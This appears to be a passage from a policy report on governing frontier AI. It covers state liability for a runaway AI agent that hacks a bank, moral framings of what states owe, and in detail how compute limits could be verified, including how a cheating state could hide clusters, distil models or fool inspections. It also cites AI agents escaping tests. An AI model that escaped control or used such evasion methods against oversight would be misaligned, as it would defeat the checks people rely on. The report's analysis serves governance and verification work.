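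The evidence would mostly be in state A, on the company's servers. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area where the evidence was. Barbados could ask for similar treatment. Even with full records, the agent's actions may be difficult to explain. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, discusses the legal challenges that complex machine-learning models create when states use AI in their own cyber operations.

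A breach would not by itself entitle Barbados to compensation. The International Court of Justice requires a claimant to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. Here the wrongful act is the failure to supervise, so Barbados would have to show that supervision would have prevented the attack. If experts thought inspectors would have found the flaw in six cases out of ten, a court would have to decide whether that was certain enough. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation because nobody had proved that Serbia could have averted it.

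Barbados would also need somewhere to bring the claim. States normally present a claim for an injured company only after the company has tried the courts of the state responsible. The International Court of Justice can then hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none. If state A were the United States or China, it could probably refuse to appear without breaking any rule.

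The bank might do better to sue the company for negligence in state A's courts. It would not have to prove anything about state A's supervision, but it would still have to deal with foreign lawyers, the company's control of the evidence and any limits state A's law places on liability.

Small states could also persuade the General Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, as island states did on climate change. This would not require consent from the United States or China. The opinion would not compensate the bank, but it could settle, before the next accident, whether the duty exists.

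### Liability without proof of carelessness

Much of this difficulty comes from having to prove that state A was careless. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for an activity pays for the damage even if they took every reasonable precaution. In the climate opinion, the Court found that the "polluter pays" principle does not apply directly between states unless a treaty says so. It left open the possibility that strict liability for hazardous activities is developing.

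In the 1972 Space Liability Convention, states accepted absolute liability, which requires no proof of fault, for damage their space objects cause on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. A state's liability also covers objects launched from its territory, even if a private company built and launched the rocket. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

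An AI treaty on the same model would change the bank case as follows.

| Question | Existing law | A rule modelled on the 1972 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Must Barbados prove that state A was careless? | Yes | No |
| Must it prove that the agent came from state A? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the bank try state A's courts first? | Usually | No |
| Does the loss of bank records count as damage? | Disputed | Only if negotiators write the definition to include it |
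| Who decides if the two states disagree? | A court, if both states accept its jurisdiction | A claims commission, though its award is binding only if both states have agreed to that |

State A would also have a reason to supervise the company and find out what it was testing before an accident, because it might have to pay for damage caused by a runaway agent. The United States, as a party to the space convention, has a similar reason to supervise private launches. It licenses them and requires launch companies to carry insurance.

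But rockets are easier to trace than AI agents, because launches are few, visible and identifiable in origin. A company could train a model in one state, run it on servers in another and sell it to a customer in a third, who then modifies it. Negotiators would have to decide which of these states counts as the launching state, or make them share the cost. If the developer had published the weights, its home state might have to pay for harm caused by changes that strangers made years later. Compensation would also be inadequate after a disaster that killed most of the people entitled to it.

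### What a new treaty would add

A treaty could state that the duty of prevention covers harm done through computers, which is the question on which the bank case is most likely to fail. It could also replace the general standard of reasonable care with specific duties, such as requiring a licence above a certain compute threshold or warning other states within 24 hours of an escape. Barbados could prove a missed deadline much more easily than a lack of reasonable care. The treaty could also commit its parties in advance to accept a court's decision.

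Compensation would need separate rules. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that liability systems confined to one territory are increasingly inadequate for AI, and outlines a global system for compensation and accountability. Tran acknowledges that rivalry between the leading powers is in tension with this aim. The Paris Call promises to clarify liability, both to protect victims and to give companies legal certainty, according to ABC Color. A treaty could do both by requiring companies to carry insurance and creating a fund for damage beyond what the insurance covers.

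States that stayed out of a treaty on frontier AI might still have legal duties. In the climate opinion, the Court said that a state outside the climate treaties still has customary duties and must show that its policies meet them. If most states agreed on how to supervise frontier developers, other governments could judge the United States or China by that standard even if either refused to join. But they would first have to establish a customary duty for AI.

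The Court also said that full compliance with the climate treaties "suggests" that a state has largely met its customary duties. This is a risk for supporters of strong rules, because a government could comply fully with a weak AI treaty and then argue that it owed other states nothing more.

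## How moral language shapes what states are said to owe

Because the law is unsettled, leaders mostly argue in moral terms, using words such as "responsibility" and "humanity". The wording has practical effects. If governments agree that people must keep control of AI but don't say which people, it is hard to blame anyone when an AI agent escapes their control.

### Five texts compared

Diplomats can strengthen or weaken a duty by changing the verb. Treaties normally use "shall", and declarations more often use "should". eTrade for all pointed out that the 2025 Paris summit declaration used the stronger "must" in one place, to say that countries must own their transition strategies. The stronger verb there protected governments' freedom to choose their own strategies.

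The Call for Control, in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The subject of that sentence is AI, which cannot owe anyone a duty. Where the text turns to UN members, it uses "explore" instead of "must".

In the Paris Call, the strength of the verb depends on the subject. According to the text on Government.nl, developers "commit" to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training, and governments "commit" to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. On liability for large-scale damage, governments only "recognize the need" for clear laws. In the sentence on independent evaluation, the signatories wrote "where appropriate" and then added "as appropriate" as well. (The Dutch page also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone as signatories, which the Canadian government's list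 does not.)

In Bridgetown, Guterres asked more of states when speaking for himself than in the appeal he issued with Barbados. Speaking for himself, he called on them to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing risks, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. In the joint appeal, the hosts ask states only "to begin discussions" on one, dpa-AFX reported. A government could meet that request by attending a single meeting. The summit's document is titled Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, but Xinhua describes it as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

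The United States and China have issued no joint moral statement on AI. Each publishes its own account, or readout, of their meetings. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman spoke of "constructive exchanges" on AI and a dialogue to follow (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

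| Text | Who bears the duty | To whom | Strength of the verb | Ground given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Companies, governments, UN members | Nobody named, though all regions should have access to expertise | "Must" for human control; "explore" for an institution | Serious risks to safety and security, and recent escapes from tests |
| Paris Call | Governments, researchers, developers | Citizens, businesses and institutions | "Commit" on tests and alerts; "recognize" on liability | A "common responsibility" for risks that cross borders |
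| Bridgetown appeal | UN members; investors of all kinds | Countries with little capacity, mainly in the Global South | "Begin discussions"; an appeal to invest | Developers' own warnings, and fragmented protections |
| New Delhi Declaration | Nobody in particular | Humanity | Mostly "take note" | AI's promise depends on shared benefits |
| US–China readouts | The two governments | Each other | "Agreed" | Managing AI's risks and benefits |

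The promises between the United States and China are the narrowest in the table and the easiest to check, since either side can see whether the channel exists. The duties in the other texts are vaguer, though they are justified by grander principles. If an AI agent from an American company hacked a bank in Barbados, Barbados could not use any of the five texts to show that the United States had broken a specific promise to it.

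### Four framings and the duty each implies

Miotti describes AI as a threat to human survival. In early 2025 he complained that a draft for the Paris summit ignored a technology that its makers admit "can end all life on Earth" (Transformer, *Leaked*, 2025). If he is right, rich and poor states alike have a duty not to build superintelligence, and no payment could make up for a breach. This leaves negotiators little to trade, and a government that doubts the danger has no reason to accept even part of the duty.

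Leaders who speak of "human control" ask states to supervise AI. A government can accept that without slowing any company, which helps explain why Stubb, Burnham and Xi can all use the phrase. The phrase is also vague about who is in control, as China's use of it shows.

Guterres and Mottley put more weight on fairness and power. Guterres said in Bridgetown that power is moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that he warned of power without responsibility. Mottley expects inequality to grow if only a few rich regions can develop and govern AI. She also objects to a handful of companies profiting from personal data, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Vashistha (2026) likewise argues in *America, China,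 and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how the United States and China build and test AI.

The duty here is to share the technology and regulate its makers. Its supporters can point to harm that has already happened. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer detection systems trained on patients in rich countries that misdiagnose people in the Global South. It also mentions an encyclical in which Pope Leo compares AI to the labour crisis of the first industrial revolution and asks for accountability and a real say for those affected. But the two parts of this duty conflict when governments share a model's weights.

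US Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that the administration wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, Aktuálně.cz reported. The administration also plans to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. This position is moral as well as strategic, since governments have special duties to their own citizens. But it makes restraint look like a failure of duty, and two countries that both try to stay ahead cannot both succeed.

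People who accept the same test results could still disagree about what to do if a company wanted to train a model that could do AI research by itself. Miotti would forbid it. Stubb would want outside evaluators to test the model first, and Mottley would ask who will pay if it causes harm in her country. An official who cares most about American leadership would want the company to finish before a Chinese competitor does.

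### Imposing grave risks on people who have not agreed

The survival framing relies heavily on an argument about consent. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their permission. A company that trains a model it might be unable to control exposes everyone to such a risk, though hardly anyone has agreed to it and people can't escape it by refusing to use AI. The company therefore wrongs them, and so does a government that could stop it and does not. American voters may have consented in some sense through their elections, but Barbadians have not. On this argument, the United States owes a duty to people abroad as well as to its own citizens.

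The usual objection is that ordinary life would become impossible. Drivers, for example, expose pedestrians to a small risk of death without asking them. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), answers that people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic can pass this test, since pedestrians benefit from roads and often drive too. Frontier AI has more trouble, because a fisherman in Barbados cannot expose OpenAI to a comparable risk in return and may gain little from its models. Developers could come closer to passing if they shared more of the benefits and gave outsiders a say. Under this test, then, whether a risk to survival is acceptable depends on fairness.

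Others reply that people might reasonably accept the risk because AI could also save their lives. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of dying early from a disease, and advanced AI would halve that to 10% but has a probability *p* of killing everyone first. With AI, the person's chance of an early death is *p* + (1 − *p*) × 10%. This equals 20% when *p* is about 11%, so someone who cares only about their own survival should accept any smaller risk. For a healthier person, whose chance of an early death would fall from 4% to 2%, the limit is about 2%. These two people would accept different levels of risk, but a developer exposes both to the same one. The calculation leaves out their children and assumes that a safer model could not provide the same medical benefit a few years later.

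A ban puts people at risk too. Those who die of a disease that AI would have cured did not consent to the ban. Many philosophers think endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them, but a government that forbids a cure does more than fail to rescue. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society which forbids people to do something merely because it might harm others should compensate them for the disadvantage. By the same reasoning, countries that already have strong AI might owe something to countries that a ban would prevent from ever building it.

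Future generations complicate the argument. They can't consent to anything, including a ban. Derek Parfit also observed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policy choices change which people are born. Someone born in 2150 into a world that AI runs badly would probably never have existed if governments had banned superintelligence, so it is hard to say that the failure to ban it made that person worse off. If everyone dies, there are no later people to wrong. Parfit thought that choosing a worse future can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody in particular. Supporters of a ban can adopt that view, or they can leave future generations out, since the argument works with only the eight billion people alive today.

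### Washington's "Super Intelligence" and Beijing's reply

Washington uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, which clashes with the narrower meaning that researchers and campaigners give the term. After the September summit, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, Mint reported, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News. China's foreign ministry did not confirm this. It said in a statement quoted by Mint that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties can seek consensus as the technology develops. China thus accepted that Americans would use the term but did not promise to use it itself.

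The ambiguity creates problems for anyone who wants to limit superintelligence. If the term is read in Washington's sense, the Statement on Superintelligence would outlaw spam filters, which gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, meanwhile, sounds like an agreement on the most extreme systems but sets no limit on how capable a model may become. If American and Chinese officials announce progress on "super intelligence", readers will not know whether they discussed the risk of losing control of AI or ordinary uses such as customer service.

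Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court would give a term its ordinary meaning unless the parties intended a special one. But ordinary meanings change, and an American negotiator could argue that this term's meaning has already changed. Negotiators can avoid the dispute by defining what they limit. For example, MIRI's limits on training operations would stay the same whatever anyone called the technology.

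Pollsters have the same problem, because a person who has heard the president call every chatbot "super intelligence" may misunderstand a question about banning superintelligence. Poll answers from before and after September 2026 may therefore not be comparable.

### What polls and experiments have found

Polls from 2025 found broad support for strict limits on AI. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted superhuman AI to be delayed until it is safe or never built. In a January YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI both campaign for such limits. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults that spring and found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development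 slowed. But 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Many Americans therefore accept two of the framings at once, and a politician can appeal to either. The poll answers, like signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence, show support for a principle rather than for the terms of a treaty. All three polls were taken before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed opinions.

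Experiments can test the effect of a framing more directly, by randomly assigning people to see different messages. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants in three experiments. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Campaigners for survival and for fairness therefore need not compete for public attention, at least over the short period such an experiment covers.

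Rivalry can move opinion the other way. Michael Horowitz, in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups might do so. People who oppose a technology in general may stop opposing it when reminded that a rival is building it. Autonomous weapons differ from an AI system nobody can control, so the finding may not carry over, but leaders in both Washington and Beijing talk about AI as a competition.

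Even firm public support may not move a government. In 2020 Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog published an experiment with 1,333 people in Japan about the treaty banning nuclear weapons. About 75% wanted their country to join and 18% were opposed, and neither policy arguments nor social pressure easily changed their views. Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, still has not joined.

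### The landmine and nuclear bans

Campaigners have twice won a ban on a weapon by changing the question governments were asking. In the early 1990s, diplomats treated anti-personnel mines as a military matter and discussed how armies should use them. Six aid and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and asked instead what mines did to civilians, often years after a war. Red Cross surgeons supplied evidence from their patients. Richard Price argues in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) that the campaign shifted the burden of proof, so that governments had to explain why they needed mines.

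Canada then took the talks out of the usual forum, where any one state could block a decision. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban, and 122 did. The United States, which wanted an exception for Korea, stayed out, as did Russia and China.

A moral framing can also lose its influence over states. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. The leaders of Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed the Call for Control later in 2026, so some governments now asking for international control of AI have recently put national defence ahead of a humanitarian ban.

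Supporters of a nuclear ban copied the method. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, they moved the discussion from deterrence to burns, radiation and the inability of any health service to cope. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

The mine ban could do a lot of good without the largest powers because many of the states that joined had mines of their own to destroy, whereas the nuclear ban mostly bound states that had no nuclear weapons. A treaty on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would look more like the nuclear ban. Campaigners would also lack evidence like the photographs of victims that helped them against mines, because the disaster they want to prevent has not happened. Existing harms, such as misdiagnosed patients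 and hacked companies, are better arguments for regulation than for a ban.

### What 135 speeches can and cannot tell

Gill told Goldberg that only three countries had mentioned AI at the General Assembly in 2017. In 2026 Gill counted 135, or 70% of the UN's 193 members. Gill described these as countries that mentioned AI, "including its risks", whereas Global Issues describes them as leaders who raised concerns about AI.

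Counting the leaders who mention AI would overstate support for controlling it, because a leader can mention AI to ask for chips or investment, or to attack regulation. Trump, for example, used his speech that week to reject any global scheme to control AI. By late November, 32 states supported the Call for Control, fewer than a quarter of the number that had mentioned AI.

The attention still helps people who want an agreement, because it gives ministers a reason to attend the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and a Swiss summit on AI the following month. But the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, were already paying attention. In an article cited by the Berliner Zeitung, Gill and Renata Dwan point out that neither country supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety.

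## Can compliance be checked?

The United States and China are unlikely to hold back their own AI developers unless each can tell whether the other is doing the same. No complete system for checking this exists yet, but researchers have worked out much of what such a system would need. They are fairly optimistic about monitoring large data centres that both sides know about, but finding data centres that a government has hidden is much harder.

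### What a verifier has to establish

In most proposals, states would begin by declaring where their large chip clusters are and what each one is used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists four things a verifier would then have to confirm: that the declared work happened as described, that the resulting models meet the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

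A cheat can choose which of these checks to face and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch a false training record 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, a careful cheat will build a hidden data centre, and the chance of detection is 30%. Using several methods against the same breach helps a great deal if they are independent. Three methods that each have a 50% chance of finding the breach would together find it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). But some methods fail together. For example, a small team loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers would probably also lie well in interviews.

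Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check AI work in six largely independent ways, but they consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Their optimism does not extend to the smallest clusters covered by MIRI's draft treaty, which would put any cluster of more than sixteen H100 chips under inspection.

### Following the chips

Anyone can copy data and algorithms and hide the copies, so most verification plans concentrate on chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the step that packages memory and processor together. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains how inspectors could use these bottlenecks. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its installation in a monitored data centre. Member states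 would normally refuse to let chips go anywhere else, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically possible today, but they do not assess the legal and commercial obstacles.

An installed chip could show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this check as new but not invasive, and recommends using export enforcement to try out verification methods for later agreements. China may be reluctant to help, since it objects to the export controls.

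Chips that companies already own are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. It is also harder to locate a chip than to identify its owner. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

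### Hidden data centres

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. In one test, an automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Electricity records can reveal a load that stays constant day and night, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also have constant loads, and inspectors would need the local utility's help to see the records.

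The table shows how quickly hidden clusters could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. The last column assumes that training becomes three times as efficient each year, so after three years a developer needs a twenty-seventh of the operations for the same result.

| Hidden cluster | Power | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time for the same result three years later |
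|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible | 7 hours | 15 minutes |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Usually visible from space unless disguised | 3 days | 2.6 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 29 days | 1 day |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 11 days |

A disguised cluster of 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month, a hundred times MIRI's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out such a cluster. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If chip tracking worked, states would also need to find hidden clusters only once, at the start of the agreement, because no new chips could reach hidden sites afterwards.

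### What the declared chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the chips and install tamper-proof cameras, but they cannot see whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a comparison between cloud companies and banks, both of which could report suspicious customers. However, a developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to report it.

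Inspectors could instead re-run parts of the training. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, along with the code and data used since the last save. The developer gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each file, a short string that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. Later, the inspectors pick some stretches of training at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats each stretch from its starting weights and compares the result with the next saved weights.

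If 1% of the record is false, checking 300 random stretches would find a false one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For a run divided into 10,000 stretches, the check would take 3% of the original computation. However, a developer might design data to fool the check, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

An accurate record of one run does not rule out another run on the same chips. Inspectors would therefore add up all the declared work and compare it with what the cluster could have done, estimated from power meters and other sensors. If this estimate were accurate to within 5% for a cluster of 100,000 chips, a developer could hide the work of 5,000 chips in the margin of error, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in six days.

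Devices that intercept the data passing between chips could limit this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data going into and out of a cluster. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did, but would not help them find undeclared chips.

Chips could also produce evidence about themselves. Some already have secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run, and confidential computing, which lets an agreed program use data without revealing the data to anyone else. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions of these features. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that designing improved chips and replacing enough of the old ones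 would take years. They think devices outside the chip might be ready after several months of focused work. Such devices can be simpler, so rivals could build or examine them together, whereas nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Until these devices are ready, states would have to rely heavily on people. Aaron Scher, who led the work on MIRI's draft, suggests modelling rewards for whistleblowers on an American programme for reporting breaches of securities law (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). That programme offers 10–30% of the money collected in penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

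A secret project is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. With ten people, it is 10%. Whistleblowing will therefore become less reliable if AI systems take over research and secret projects need fewer staff.

Intelligence agencies can look for another state's hidden projects without its consent. American and Soviet arms treaties allowed each side to use its own satellites and other technical means to check compliance, and forbade interference with them. But a government may be unable to show its evidence to others without exposing a source. It could ask for a short-notice inspection instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request one at any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

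Researchers do not yet know what it would cost to install monitoring devices at scale, so the table gives only relative costs.

| Method | Readiness | Cost | Intrusiveness | A breach it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking from the factory | Technically possible now | Moderate, because there are few factories | Moderate | Use of chips hidden before tracking began |
| Satellites and power records | In use now | Low | Low for satellites, higher for power records | A small or disguised data centre |
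| On-site inspection | Possible now | Moderate to high, with staff at every site | High | Forbidden work that looks like permitted work |
| Network devices and power sensors | Months to years away | High at scale | Moderate if the raw data stay secret | Work on undeclared chips, or small runs if inspectors have only power sensors |
| Re-running parts of training | Still needs research | Moderate, plus a trusted data centre | High unless the data stay secret | A separate run that the developer did not declare |
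| Secure features in chips | Basic versions exist; strong ones are years away | High if old chips need replacing | Low to moderate | Work on hacked or older chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Low | Low for reports, high for compulsory interviews | A project with a small, loyal staff |
| National intelligence | In use now | High, but states already pay for it | High | A small project with good security |

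### How a fixed limit loses its force

Better training methods would weaken a compute limit even if inspection were perfect. At the same threefold yearly gain, after three years a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations at the start. To hold models to the original level of ability, states would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² operations and inspect many smaller clusters. As limits fall, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before checks on declared chips, which inspectors can still monitor individually.

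Recent evidence suggests that AI progress may have sped up. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of the company's code. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

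More computing power also lowers loss, so this does not mean that training efficiency is improving seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and partly to automation. The change may also be partly temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Still, negotiators would take a risk if they set a limit for several years on the assumption that the earlier pace will return.

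OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. A limit on loss would still work if pretraining became more efficient, because the improvement would show up in the loss. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

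Comparing companies is difficult too. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Microsoft could publish a directly comparable figure, 0.819, because it had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text into tokens in the same way. A company close to a limit would also want its loss to look high, and could achieve this by submitting a weaker model. Inspectors would have to confirm that they were testing the model the company had actually trained.

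A developer can also get around a compute limit by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the developer starts with a published model of 30 billion parameters and collects ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each from the stronger model. Training on these answers takes 1.8 × 10²¹ operations by the 6 × N × D rule. That is below every training threshold in MIRI's draft, and sixteen H100s could do the training in just over three days. The company that runs the stronger model might notice an account asking millions of questions, but the developer could spread them over many accounts. The copy will usually be weaker than the original, so distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

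### Why tests are easier to check than research

A company that has to test a model can show inspectors the model and the test record, and they can repeat the test, whereas a state that has to prevent a type of research must show that no such research took place. Baker and colleagues note that narrower claims let a verifier skip or simplify some of the four tasks.

A rule that requires testing is harder to check if it covers every model a company builds, because inspectors then have to make sure there are no undisclosed models. A rule that covers only released models avoids this problem but leaves out internal prototypes. Inspectors would find it harder still to check whether a model is safe. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for safety rules because the science of AI safety is still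 underdeveloped.

Research needs much less equipment than a frontier training run. Scher reports that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger, more visible clusters to find out which ideas matter.

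Scher's 28 possible checks include automated review of companies' code and full-time auditors at the leading laboratories. American regulators have had resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also expects a ban to cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave, but calls this figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain in efficiency would take ten years instead of one. Compute limits would then stay effective for much longer, even though some researchers would break the law. The estimate becomes less plausible if AI systems can do the research with little human help.

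### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Inspectors who can examine a model might steal it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. The developer would encrypt its model and send it there, and the commitments made during training would prove that it was the right one. Agreed software would run the inspectors' tests, and only the results would leave the building.

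A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits of information. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contain more than a trillion bits, so inspectors could not copy the model from its test results, although a cleverly designed test might reveal a smaller secret.

Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Harack and colleagues propose letting both sides examine the equipment while keeping the test content secret. Software could limit what a test can extract. The British AI Security Institute has already run confidential safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that works on privacy technology. Protecting a shared data centre from the intelligence services of major powers would be much harder and needs further research.

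States may also want to keep the locations of their data centres secret, because a list could help an enemy choose targets. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### How much warning is enough?

Detection is useful only if other states still have time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. It needs more than six months because 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

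But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in the model computing power doubles every six months. After two years, the country behind could catch up in 5.74 months. In Gan's main example, once the warning time falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from the agreement. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If it costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth making at all.

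Gan tests these numbers against a five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The numbers are illustrations based on assumed values, and other assumptions can make the problem harder. For example, if the lagging country had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start.

The warning time has to cover the response to a violation as well as its detection. Suppose intelligence agencies need three months to find a hidden cluster, the accused government takes a month to answer questions, and its rival needs two months to restart its own programme. Those six months fit into the 12 available at the start of Gan's pause, but not into the 5.74 months left after two years.

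Experts disagree about whether verification can be good enough in time. Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort could make rules on data centres verifiable, even if training methods improve quickly and developers can spread training over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident that hidden computing clusters can be found. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold back an AI ability indefinitely, and think it should give states time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before they spread.

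Gan and Miotti also differ on when a breach becomes decisive. Gan's calculation concerns a country that loses its lead. Miotti fears that nobody could control a superintelligence, which would make the breach decisive once someone built one. The warning time would then be no longer than the project to build it, and the final training run might take only a few months. States could gain time by restricting the production of new chips, which Baker and colleagues consider costly, but this would not stop anyone from using chips they had already hidden.

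## Would the leading powers gain by restraining themselves?

Inspectors could tell the United States whether China is racing ahead, and vice versa, but neither government will restrain its own developers unless it expects to gain from doing so. That expectation depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is and what it thinks its rival will do. A simple game-theory model shows how these two beliefs interact.

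### A game with two states

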